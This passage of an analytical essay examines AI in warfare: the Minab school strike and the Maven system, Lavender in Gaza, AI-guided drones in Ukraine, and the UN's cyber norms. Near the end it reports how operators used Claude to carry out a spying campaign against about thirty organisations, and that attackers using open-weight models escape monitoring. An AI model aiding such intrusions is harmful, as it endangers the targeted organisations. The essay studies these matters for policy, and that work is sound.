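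A thousand targets in a day puts great pressure on these checks. If a careful check takes three hours, a thousand would take 3,000 hours, or the work of 250 people on twelve-hour shifts. If each check took 20 seconds, one person could approve the whole list in less than six hours. Central Command may have prepared many of the targets long before the war, and nobody has said publicly how long anyone spent on the school. Still, unless the number of checkers grows with the number of suggested targets, either the checks will get shorter or strikes will be delayed.

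### Four reported failures

In September 2026 Bloomberg published an investigation citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to Erfan's (2026) summary, those officials named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes further than the summary because it names AI as the only cause.

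The intelligence failure is the best documented of the four. People briefed on the preliminary findings told the New York Times that Central Command officers had set the coordinates using old Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school as part of the base. The agency had a chance to correct this in 2019, when, according to The Decoder, an analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several more times without updating its entry.

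Repeated reviews are valuable only if they draw on different information. If a list of 1,000 targets includes ten mistakes and each reviewer independently catches 80 per cent of those that remain, the first review will leave two on average and the second will usually leave none. But if every reviewer consults the same wrong entries, all ten mistakes can remain after any number of reviews.

The New York Times reported that the images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the wall had stood for at least three years, and Reuters found that the school's coloured walls were visible from space as early as 2018. If both reports are right, the images' age does not fully explain the error. Someone may have looked at an image of a school and trusted the label, or not looked closely.

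Unnamed officials also told Cohen of a more serious lapse, in which senior commanders rushing to supply targets at the start of the war bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that the warnings were built into the Pentagon's own target-development platform.

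The staff cuts affected the people whose job was to prevent such accidents. Congress had created a Pentagon office for this purpose, and Hegseth had begun dismantling it and related safeguards before the war. A March article in Lawfare urged investigators to ask whether this had helped make the attack possible. Bloomberg's sources evidently thought it had, though the public evidence does not show which check the lost staff would have carried out.

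AI's part is the least certain. In March, officials said it was unlikely that an AI-assisted system had caused the error. By October, Bloomberg had found that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts can be true, since Maven may have passed on the agency's old label. Just Security had raised that possibility early on, warning that such a system could carry an old error into a strike plan "with a false aura of analytical confidence". An officer who might question a name in a ten-year-old file may assume it is current when it appears on a modern screen next to live drone footage.

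### Distinction and precaution, step by step

Distinction (aiming only at military objects) and precaution (checking as far as feasible) apply differently at each step.

| Step | Distinction | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| **The agency's database kept the old military label** | The label could not make the school a lawful target. What counted was the building's use on the day. | Analysts had about ten years to correct the entry for a building that could not move. |
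| **Officers set coordinates from that entry** | In case of doubt, the law presumes that a school is civilian. | Officers could have compared the entry with recent commercial images or looked the school up online. |
| **Maven reportedly recommended the site** | A recommendation does not change a building's legal status. | Its users needed to know how old the underlying data were. |
| **Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data** | It becomes harder to call their belief that the site was military reasonable. | They could have ordered a new check or left the building off the first day's list. |
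| **More missiles followed the first** | Each was a further attack on a civilian building. | Anyone who saw children fleeing had to call off the remaining missiles if that was still possible. |

The last row depends on the timing of the strikes. Just Security treats the repeated strikes as a separate problem, partly because of reports that the principal moved children to a prayer room after the first missile and that the second missile hit that room. A Red Crescent doctor gave the same account. But if less than a minute passed between the strikes, as the teacher in the yard said, hardly anyone could have assessed the first impact before the second. Several families also remember the calls to parents coming before any missile fell. The earlier steps in the table are therefore stronger grounds for finding a violation.

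Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded in March that the military had clearly not taken all feasible precautions, even if nobody had meant to hit a school. That conclusion is hard to dispute on the evidence now public. A defender of the strike could answer that "feasible" means feasible in war, with a thousand targets and little time. That argument has some force for a unit under fire, but much less for a government that chose the day the war began and was attacking a fixed building.

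### Whether it was a war crime

Not every violation of the laws of war is a crime. A state that breaks the rule of precaution through carelessness owes an investigation and reparations. But to convict an individual, a court must also establish what that person knew or intended.

The most prominent finding against the United States came on 17 September from a fact-finding mission of independent experts that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022 to examine abuses in Iran. The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) quotes the main steps in its reasoning. The mission concluded that the missiles hit what they were aimed at, so the school was not collateral damage from the attack on the base. It also found that the failure to identify the building as a school went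 "beyond mere negligence", and that the United States had acted wilfully, in the sense of recklessly.

The mission found that American forces meant to hit the school building, but it did not find that they knew children were inside, so headlines saying that the United States "intentionally targeted" a school can mislead. Even a strike with an accurate missile can be "indiscriminate" in law, because the term covers any attack that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective. Amnesty International (2026) had used the same category in March.

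The main legal dispute is over recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway. The mission treated recklessness as enough for a war crime. Six months earlier, Just Security doubted that it would be enough under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's treaty, because the statute generally requires intent and knowledge. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the treaty. Just Security thought a court-martial for dereliction of duty was more realistic, since prosecutors would only have to show that a service member knew, or should have known, of a duty to check the target and neglected it.

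The later reports of bypassed warnings strengthen the mission's case. In March, Just Security thought commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible because there was no evidence that anyone had warned them of the mistake. If CNN's sources are right, commanders did have warnings, but these were about old data in general. Nobody has reported that a commander learned this building was a school. The warnings are probably enough to support an accusation of recklessness, but a court would want to see them and know who dismissed them. The law scholar Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

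A White House spokesperson said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, and the State Department said that it gave the UN-backed mission's findings no credibility, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This response is discouraging for the rules-based order because the US government neither admitted a mistake nor offered a legal defence that others could examine. The mission's report is not binding, though prosecutors could one day use it.

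### Lavender in Gaza

Minab was not the first case in which officers reportedly approved an AI system's suggestions with little checking. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The officers said it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war.

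According to the officers, the army had checked a sample by hand, found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time, and then approved its lists for wide use. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. If the error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it wrongly. The officer's check would have caught few of these errors, because most of the people wrongly listed were also men. A man who shared a name or a telephone with a militant, for example, would have passed it.

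The Israeli military denied the central claim. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The two sides may disagree partly about wording, since a database that combines many sources into a rating could fit both descriptions. But they directly disagree about how much checking took place, and outsiders have no records that could settle that dispute.

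Lavender and Maven raise different legal problems. Lavender reportedly misidentified people, and the army allegedly accepted a known error rate in advance. A commander who knows that one name in ten is wrong needs a check that can find the wrong ones. At Minab, the error concerned a building that anyone could have looked up, so almost any new check would have caught the error.

### Whether AI can reduce civilian harm

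The case for using AI in targeting starts with the mistakes people have made without it. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners relied on an outdated map. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children, after analysts watched an aid worker's car for hours and misread what they saw. Tired or hurried people see what they expect, and software could at least flag evidence that does not fit.

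The Minab strike is some of the best evidence for this view. Commercial satellite images, the school's website and an analyst's note all had the correct information, but nobody put them together. AI is good at searching scattered records for contradictions. A program that compared each entry in the target database with recent images and public maps could have flagged the school in seconds, long before the war. The duty of precaution might even come to require such checks.

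Central Command has drawn a similar conclusion. After the strike, it tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This could help if the new checks use sources that the target database does not, since an AI that reads the same database would repeat its mistakes. Another warning won't help if commanders can dismiss it, as they reportedly did the earlier ones. The change therefore matters most if an outdated entry blocks a strike until someone has re-examined the site.

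The evidence on AI's effects so far is less encouraging. In November 2026 Shabibi published an analysis of American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's models in December 2017. The models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after Maven's introduction, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it.

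That finding counts against confident claims that AI makes strikes cleaner, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes the algorithms assisted remains classified, so outsiders cannot compare assisted strikes with unassisted ones. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia earlier in 2017. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told the journalist Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. Early computer vision systems were also much weaker than those of 2026.

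An incident in Syria shows how better detection can still lead to harm. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, a farm labourer named Barakat, said he and two friends were driving home from work. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, the software correctly detected the vehicle but could not identify the people inside.

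AI can also make each strike safer and still increase the number of civilians killed. Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes and four hit the wrong target. AI then halves the error rate to 2 per cent but finds so many more targets that the air force carries out 300 strikes, of which six go wrong. Supporters could correctly cite the lower error rate and critics the two additional mistakes, so outsiders would need both the number of strikes and the number of errors to judge the system. Armed forces rarely publish either in full.

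### Who answers for an approved recommendation

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. He is probably right, because American doctrine requires a human to make that decision, though he was not reporting the inquiry's findings. If he is right, a machine did not choose on its own to bomb the school, but his remark does not establish what the person who approved the strike knew.

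Maven's role gives nobody a legal excuse. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether an officer or a program first proposed the target, and Just Security argues that commanders cannot delegate the duty to verify a target to an algorithm. Holding any particular person responsible is harder. The analyst who noticed the school wrote it down. The officer who set the coordinates used the official database, and the lawyer and the commander reviewed a file that listed a naval building. Each can blame someone else for the mistake, and with AI in the chain, they can also blame the software.

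A law that punished only people who knew the truth would make this worse, because officers who checked less would be safer from prosecution. Liability for recklessness or dereliction of duty removes much of the incentive not to check. But to prove either, prosecutors need a record of what the system recommended, which data it used, what warnings appeared, who dismissed them and how long the review took. A platform that issues warnings can keep such a record automatically, which could make an AI-assisted strike easier to investigate than one planned on paper.

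The obstacle at Minab has been the government's refusal to publish what it knows. Most proposed treaties on autonomous weapons would not help, because they leave out decision-support systems such as Maven. Armed forces could accept a duty to keep targeting records, and to show them to an independent investigator after a strike that kills many civilians, without first agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is.

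## Drones in Ukraine: whether AI favours attack or defence on the battlefield

At Minab, AI helped people in a headquarters to choose a target. Russia and Ukraine also put AI on their weapons, where it can steer a drone into a target after the pilot has lost contact. No other war offers as much evidence on whether such weapons help armies to attack or to defend. So far they have done both. Drones have helped defenders by making the ground near the front very hard to cross, and attackers by making it cheap to hit cities, power plants and airfields hundreds of kilometres behind the front.

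### What the drones do without a pilot

The most common weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with an explosive charge. Its pilot watches through the drone's camera and steers it into the target, usually by radio. In October 2025 Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that most drones at the front were still remotely controlled and did not work together.

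The radio link is the drones' weak point. A jammer floods the drone's frequencies with noise, and the pilot loses the video feed or the controls. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team until early 2025 and left disillusioned after finding the drones highly vulnerable to jamming. Both armies have since found ways around jamming. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries a signal that jammers can't block. Others carry software that can complete the attack without the pilot.

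With this kind of AI guidance, the pilot flies the drone towards the target and marks it on the screen. The software then tracks the marked object through the camera and steers towards it, even if the radio link drops. According to Litnarovych's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, the software takes over for the final several hundred metres. Because a person has chosen what to hit, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense of one that selects its own targets. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* still described drones that generally needed an operator to identify the target.

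Fifteen months later the situation was less clear. The Hornet, an American-made drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres, has an optical system that can detect, track and engage targets by itself. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. The source's account does not show how often a person picked the target first.

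Russia may have gone further. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that in October 2025 Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a Russian strike drone that identifies and selects targets independently. If that description is right, the V2U meets any common definition of an autonomous weapon. Frontliner is a Ukrainian outlet, though, and even if the drone can select its own targets, it may select them poorly.

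Interceptor drones chase and destroy other drones, above all the Shahed, a slow, long-range attack drone of Iranian design that Russia launches in large numbers. Human pilots began flying interceptors in August 2025. Varenikova (2026) reported that between November 2025 and June 2026 interceptors made dozens of AI-assisted strikes, in which the weapon locked on and finished the attack without further human help. These strikes are a tiny share of the drones that Ukraine shoots down. More autonomy would let interceptors launch automatically when radar detects an attack, but Ukraine's deputy defence minister told the BBC in late 2025 that fully automated interceptors did not yet exist (*The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*).

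Automatically shooting down an unmanned aircraft raises few of the legal problems in the previous case, because no one is on board. The same software in a drone that targets soldiers would have to distinguish combatants from civilians.

### Hit rates, casualties and the deadly zone

Public figures on how much AI guidance helps predate the current drones. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites a Ukrainian official who told Reuters in 2024 that the hit rate of manually piloted drones had fallen to 30–50 per cent and predicted a rate of about 80 per cent with AI. Breaking Defense (March 2025) reported an estimate that AI-guided drones were three or four times as likely to hit as remote-controlled ones.

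The two estimates do not fit together well. If manual drones hit half the time, AI could at most double their success rate. A fourfold improvement is possible only if the manual rate is 25 per cent or lower, which may be true of units that face heavy jamming. No single multiplier therefore applies to the whole front, because the benefit depends on how well drones perform without AI. It also depends on the target. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with moving vehicles. The steady attacks on Russian supply convoys in 2026 suggest that at least some newer systems do better.

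Casualty estimates agree more closely. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, attribute 75–85 per cent of casualties in the frontline kill zone to drones. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) that drone units make up 20 per cent of Ukraine's forces but inflict over 80 per cent of Russian casualties. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, since most of these drones had human pilots. Drones also film their own strikes, so armies may count drone casualties more completely than those from artillery or mines.

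The kill zone is the area in which anything that moves risks attack. Horowitz and colleagues found that Ukrainian drones were expanding it with strikes 30 to 100 kilometres behind the front, and that some roads Russia had used since 2022 had become unusable. Axe puts the zone in which AI-guided drones attack supply convoys at around 240 kilometres (150 miles). These distances measure how far drones reach. A truck 100 kilometres behind the front is in danger, but much less than a soldier crossing a field within sight of enemy trenches.

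### At the front, drones help the defender

A large assault needs soldiers and vehicles in one place, and drone operators can see them gather. According to Zagorodnyuk, attempts to mass troops usually end in losses before the troops meet any enemy infantry. Russia has largely given up large formations and instead sends a handful of soldiers at a time, who hide and advance gradually. These small groups can occupy a few ruined houses, but they cannot easily push through a gap in the defences and keep advancing.

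The pace of the war fits this account. Russian troops inside the town of Pokrovsk advanced an average of 120 metres a day between 31 July and 26 November 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 26, 2025* (2025). In 2025 Russia seized 4,831 square kilometres of Ukraine, or about 0.8 per cent of the country, according to the institute's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 31, 2025* (2025).

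In 2026 even that advance stopped. Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026) calculated a net Russian loss of 27 square kilometres in October. Ukraine's General Staff put Russian killed and seriously wounded that month at 54,400, though this figure comes from one of the combatants and may be too high. Estimates conflict for November. Smart and Pfarrer (2026), in *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*, cite a net Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometres, while the Ukrainian reporter Костенко (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, describes a net Russian loss, with 88 square kilometres retaken. Either change is tiny for a front about 700 miles long.

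Mines, trenches and fortified towns also slow attackers, as they did before drones. Drones can also help an attacker, because defenders who can neither see nor resupply lose much of their advantage. In February 2026 Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days, which Horowitz and colleagues attribute in large part to its expanded drone operations. Ukrainian drones had been hitting the radars and jammers that protected Russian troops, and supplies could not reach the front reliably.

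### Behind the front, drones help the attacker

Russia launched over 54,000 long-range drones, an average of almost 150 a day, and over 1,900 missiles at Ukraine in 2025, according to the same year-end assessment by the Institute for the Study of War. By spring 2026, a single night's attack could include nearly a thousand drones. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026* (Bern, 2026) found that Russia was intensifying its strikes on Kyiv and other cities, with three daytime attacks in a row.

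Most of these drones fail, but they are cheap enough that this hardly matters. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, estimates that a Shahed costs $35,000 and hits its target less than 10 per cent of the time. At a 10 per cent hit rate, each hit costs Russia $350,000, whereas a large power transformer costs millions and can take more than a year to replace.

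Ukraine uses the same method. In June 2025 it attacked Russian bombers on their airfields with small drones. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reported that these drones could find and strike aircraft after losing their signal. Ukraine's longer-range drones have hit oil refineries so often that parts of Russia now ration fuel. At sea, Scharre noted, Ukraine neutralised a fleet of warships worth hundreds of millions of dollars with drone boats that cost a few tens of millions.

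### What it costs to stop a drone

Whether attacks deep behind the front line remain worthwhile depends partly on how much it costs to stop them. The defender's average cost per drone destroyed is the price of one interceptor divided by its chance of a kill. If an interceptor costs $5,000 and succeeds half the time, the defender needs two on average and spends $10,000 for each drone destroyed.

C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026) gives the prices and the interceptor drone's success rate below. The calculation assumes that the missiles never miss, which favours the missiles.

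| | Price of one | Chance of a kill | Cost per Shahed destroyed | Compared with a $35,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patriot missile** | $3,000,000 | 100% (assumed) | $3,000,000 | About 86 times as much |
| **NASAMS missile** | $1,000,000 | 100% (assumed) | $1,000,000 | About 29 times as much |
| **Interceptor drone** | $5,000 | 60% | About $8,300 | About a quarter as much |

Missiles cost the defender far more than the Shaheds they destroy, even if every missile hits. Interceptor drones cost less per Shahed destroyed than the Shahed itself, as long as more than one in seven succeeds. In razomua.media's *Ukraine 400 Times More Effective at Intercepting “Shaheds”*, the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, gives a slightly higher cost of about $10,000 per Shahed destroyed. That would fit a success rate nearer 50 per cent, or crews that send more than one interceptor at each target.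 UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Interceptor Drones Now Account for 30% of Air Defense Kills* reports that a Shahed can cost more than $100,000, which would increase the interceptor's cost advantage.

The supply of interceptors has also grown. Euronews (2026) reported that Ukrainian units were receiving more than 1,500 a day in January, while Zelensky estimated Russian attacks at 350 to 500 drones a day. The evidence that deep strikes have a lasting cost advantage is therefore weaker than it was in 2024.

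The attacker's advantage has not disappeared, for two reasons. Russia is fitting some drones with jet engines, and StrategyPage's *Air Defense* warns that propeller-driven interceptors will struggle to catch them. Drone attacks also use up missiles, including Patriots, that Ukraine needs against ballistic missiles. CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* puts Ukraine's interception rate for Shahed-type drones often above 85 per cent, but its rate for ballistic missiles in 2026 at only 10.2 per cent.

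### Why the effects differ, and how much is technology

At the front, cheap camera drones favour the defender. They make movement dangerous, and the attacker has to move while the defender can hide. A power station is harder to defend because it cannot hide or move, its coordinates are public, and the attacker chooses when and from which direction to strike.

The defender must also spread its interceptors across many sites, while the attacker can concentrate its drones on one. Suppose a country divides 1,500 interceptors evenly among 100 sites. At a 60 per cent success rate, the 15 at each site will stop about nine drones. If 50 drones attack one site, about 41 get through, although the country has 30 interceptors for every attacking drone. Radar warning and mobile crews reduce the problem, but short-range interceptors can't cross the country in time.

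An army at the front wants to take and hold ground, which drones cannot do alone, while a long-range strike on a refinery succeeds if it does damage. Jervis defined an offensive advantage largely by how easily a state can take territory, and by that measure the war in Ukraine favours defence. Thousands of long-range strikes have badly hurt both countries without winning territory for either.

Some researchers doubt that weapons decide whether attack or defence has the advantage. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that force employment, meaning how an army uses the weapons it has, matters most. Troops can survive very lethal weapons if they spread out, use cover and coordinate infantry with artillery, but will suffer if they don't, whatever their equipment. Biddle's main evidence is that armies with similar technology have had very different results. Ukraine's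 record fits this argument, since its army broke through thinly held lines near Kharkiv in 2022 but failed against deep, well-prepared ones in the south in 2023.

Later events further support this view. The Institute for the Study of War credited Russia's faster advance in 2025 to a new operational plan and changed assault tactics, with technology in a supporting role. A speaker in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributed Ukraine's recovery partly to drones but much more to better coordination of drones, infantry and artillery. The timing also counts against a purely technical explanation, because Ukraine made its large gains in February 2026, before AI-guided drones began sustained attacks on supply convoys that spring.

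Still, Biddle's argument can be overstated. Russian soldiers advance in groups of three or four because drones kill larger groups, so the technology has shaped the tactics. Drones seem to have made attacking more dangerous for every army, with skill determining which armies can still do it. If so, buying a better drone does not guarantee a country a quick victory.

### Why neither army has proposed limits

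A limit on offensive drones would need a way to distinguish them from defensive ones, but the same model can serve either purpose. A Hornet drone that destroys a truck full of Russian assault troops is defending Ukraine's line. The same model can also destroy the ammunition that Russian defenders need to stop a Ukrainian advance. Even an interceptor can support an attack by protecting the advancing troops from enemy drones.

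Range is the best candidate for a dividing line, since a drone that flies 20 kilometres cannot reach a distant refinery. The INF Treaty classified missiles by range. But the drones that now matter most fly between 30 and 300 kilometres, far enough to hit both supply trucks and border cities. Builders can also often extend a drone's range by replacing some of its explosive with fuel.

The parts that make drones autonomous would also be hard to restrict. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identified 705 AI-related components in Russian unmanned systems. More than half came from US-based companies, and they were mostly ordinary commercial electronics. Export controls might raise prices or delay deliveries, but Russia can obtain the parts through their many civilian buyers.

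Zelensky asked the UN General Assembly in September 2025 for global rules on AI in weapons. Yet neither army has proposed limits on the drones it is using in this war. Ukraine uses drones to make up for having fewer soldiers and less money than Russia. A ban on AI guidance would also make its drones more vulnerable to Russian jamming. Russia relies on cheap drones to wear down Ukrainian air defences. Hiebert recounts in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that when other states stressed human control of AI weapons at the UN in May 2023, a Russian diplomat replied that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different".

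Each side also has reason to hope that it will make the next improvement. Ukrainian units modify drones within weeks, sometimes days, so a negotiated limit on a particular model could be obsolete before anyone signed it. Inspection would be an even bigger problem, because Ukraine protects its drone industry by scattering it among many small workshops, and Russia could use an inspector's list of those workshops to choose targets. The problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that checking compliance can reveal too much, is most severe between states already at war.

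Limits on what drones may attack avoid most of these difficulties. President Trump asked Ukraine in September and again in October 2026 to stop hitting Russian refineries, and Hill (2026), in *Ukraine Update*, records a pause from 15 to 30 October. Observers could see that the strikes had stopped without inspecting a drone or its software. But Russia gave up nothing in return and used the pause to repair its refineries and raise fuel production. Ukraine then resumed its attacks. A halt that also covered Russian strikes on Ukrainian power plants would be just as easy to observe and would give both governments something to lose by breaking it.

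## AI in cyber attack and defence

A pause in cyber operations is much harder to observe than a pause in drone strikes on refineries, because a victim may not notice an intrusion for years and may never learn who was behind it. States have agreed on voluntary norms for how they use cyber weapons but have never agreed to limit the weapons themselves. AI adds to the difficulty because it finds flaws in software faster than people can.

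### Why cyber weapons resist arms control

The most valuable cyber weapons exploit zero days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, count four in Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges. After security researchers analysed the worm in 2010, Microsoft repaired the flaws. A government that showed such a weapon to inspectors would risk losing it in the same way.

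Spying and attack are hard to tell apart in cyberspace because both begin with the same kind of break-in. Suppose engineers at a power company find a foreign program that has copied the layout of the control system. The intruder may only want to learn how the grid works, or may be preparing to switch it off in a war. States have never banned peacetime spying on each other, so a treaty against attack tools would have to exempt spying tools, which are largely the same.

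Publicly attributing a cyber attack can take months. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from an update to Ukrainian accounting software, destroyed data across Ukraine and reached companies abroad, including the Danish shipping line Maersk. American officials later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. Private analysts suspected Russia within days, but Britain and the United States did not publicly blame the Russian military until February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. Russia denied responsibility. A government that wants to justify retaliation needs evidence it can defend in public, and much of that evidence comes from spying it would rather not reveal.

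NotPetya also spread easily from offices in one country to offices around the world. Armed forces use many of the same operating systems, cables and cloud services as civilians, so nobody could draw a clear boundary around military networks. Stuxnet spread widely too, but its designers built it to damage only one configuration of equipment, while NotPetya damaged almost everything it reached. A rule about conduct can distinguish between the two, even though no inspector could have counted either weapon beforehand.

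### The UN norms and how states have kept them

The UN's main achievement on cyber weapons is a set of eleven voluntary norms of conduct, which a group of government experts agreed on in 2015 and the General Assembly then endorsed. According to Meyer's (2026) summary in *Global Cyber Security*, states should not attack critical infrastructure that the public depends on, or the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents. They should not use proxies or let anyone launch attacks from their territory. They should also encourage people who find software flaws to report them responsibly.

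States have often ignored these norms. NotPetya came only two years after the experts agreed on them. Meyer, an adviser to the Swiss group ICT4Peace, points to the malware that states have placed in their rivals' power grids, transport controls and water systems. In February 2024 American agencies said Chinese hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. China denied this. In 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had placed code in Russia's power grid.

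It is debatable whether dormant code breaks the norm on infrastructure. The 2015 text covers activity that intentionally damages infrastructure or impairs its service to the public, and a program that has not yet acted has done neither. A state can therefore prepare to cut off a city's power and still say that it complies. Known attacks that cut off power have been much rarer than intrusions that could have, but fear of retaliation may explain that better than the norm does.

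The law is also unsettled. Meyer writes that governments agree the UN Charter applies in cyberspace but have put off deciding how. For example, an operation that freezes a country's banks for a week may do great harm without clearly being an armed attack that permits self-defence. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, finds that only 37 of the 193 UN members have published their positions on such matters, which leaves critics little to hold the other states to.

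In 2026 a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, took over talks that a series of temporary groups had conducted for more than 25 years. States had agreed on its design in a July 2025 report. Negotiators had watered down the report's language on carrying out cyber norms, according to ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*. The forum held its first full session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the first meetings of the forum's working groups for 7 to 11 December.

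At the July session, delegates described AI as a force multiplier that automates the search for flaws and lets attackers with fewer resources do more, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) records that Russia called for legally binding agreements. A binding treaty would have more legal force, but it would not make secret code easier to inspect. Governments also disagreed over objections to accrediting outside organisations. That dispute matters because private companies and researchers hold much of the evidence about who attacked whom.

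The Mechanism has no way yet to examine whether states keep their promises. ICT4Peace has proposed a peer review like the one at the UN Human Rights Council, where governments question each other's records. States would probably evade questions about their own operations, but they would have to do so in public. The older confidence-building measures are more modest. The most concrete is a directory, in place since May 2024, of diplomats and technical experts to contact after an incident. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines how such norms and measures might carry over to military AI.

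### A spying campaign run largely by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a spying campaign that used its model Claude. The company had noticed the activity in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. China rejected the accusation. The operators used Claude to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people intervened at only a few decision points.

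That percentage measures how much of the work the model did, not the work's importance. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret. Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to check its account. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found growing evidence of AI use in real attacks, but that evidence also came from analyses by AI companies.

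Anthropic could describe the campaign because the operators were using a model on its servers. If they had run a downloaded model on their own computers, no company would have had a record of their prompts. AI companies can sometimes help with attribution, but they will lose that ability as attackers move to models that nobody monitors.

### What models could find and fix by late 2026

The campaign took place before the largest jump in AI's cyber abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. They work for Anthropic, but the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability that month, from Mythos Preview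 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. In August, China's Zhipu reported similar work with its GLM-5.3 model. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) gives the company's count as 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. Some had gone undetected for about 40 years.

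These totals count flaws found, and the number repaired may be much lower. AI can help with repairs too. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the competing AI systems found 54 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. But a repair protects users only once they install it, and a hospital may have to take equipment out of service to do so.

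Tests of attacking skill also have limits. AISI uses simulated networks, and a full attack on one of them involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulations have no active defenders, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. Success in them is therefore better evidence of a model's ability to attack weakly defended networks, of which there are many, than well-guarded ones.

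### How soon others catch up

Open-weight models have parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Their developers cannot monitor users or withdraw a model after release, so defenders have until open-weight models match the best closed ones to prepare.

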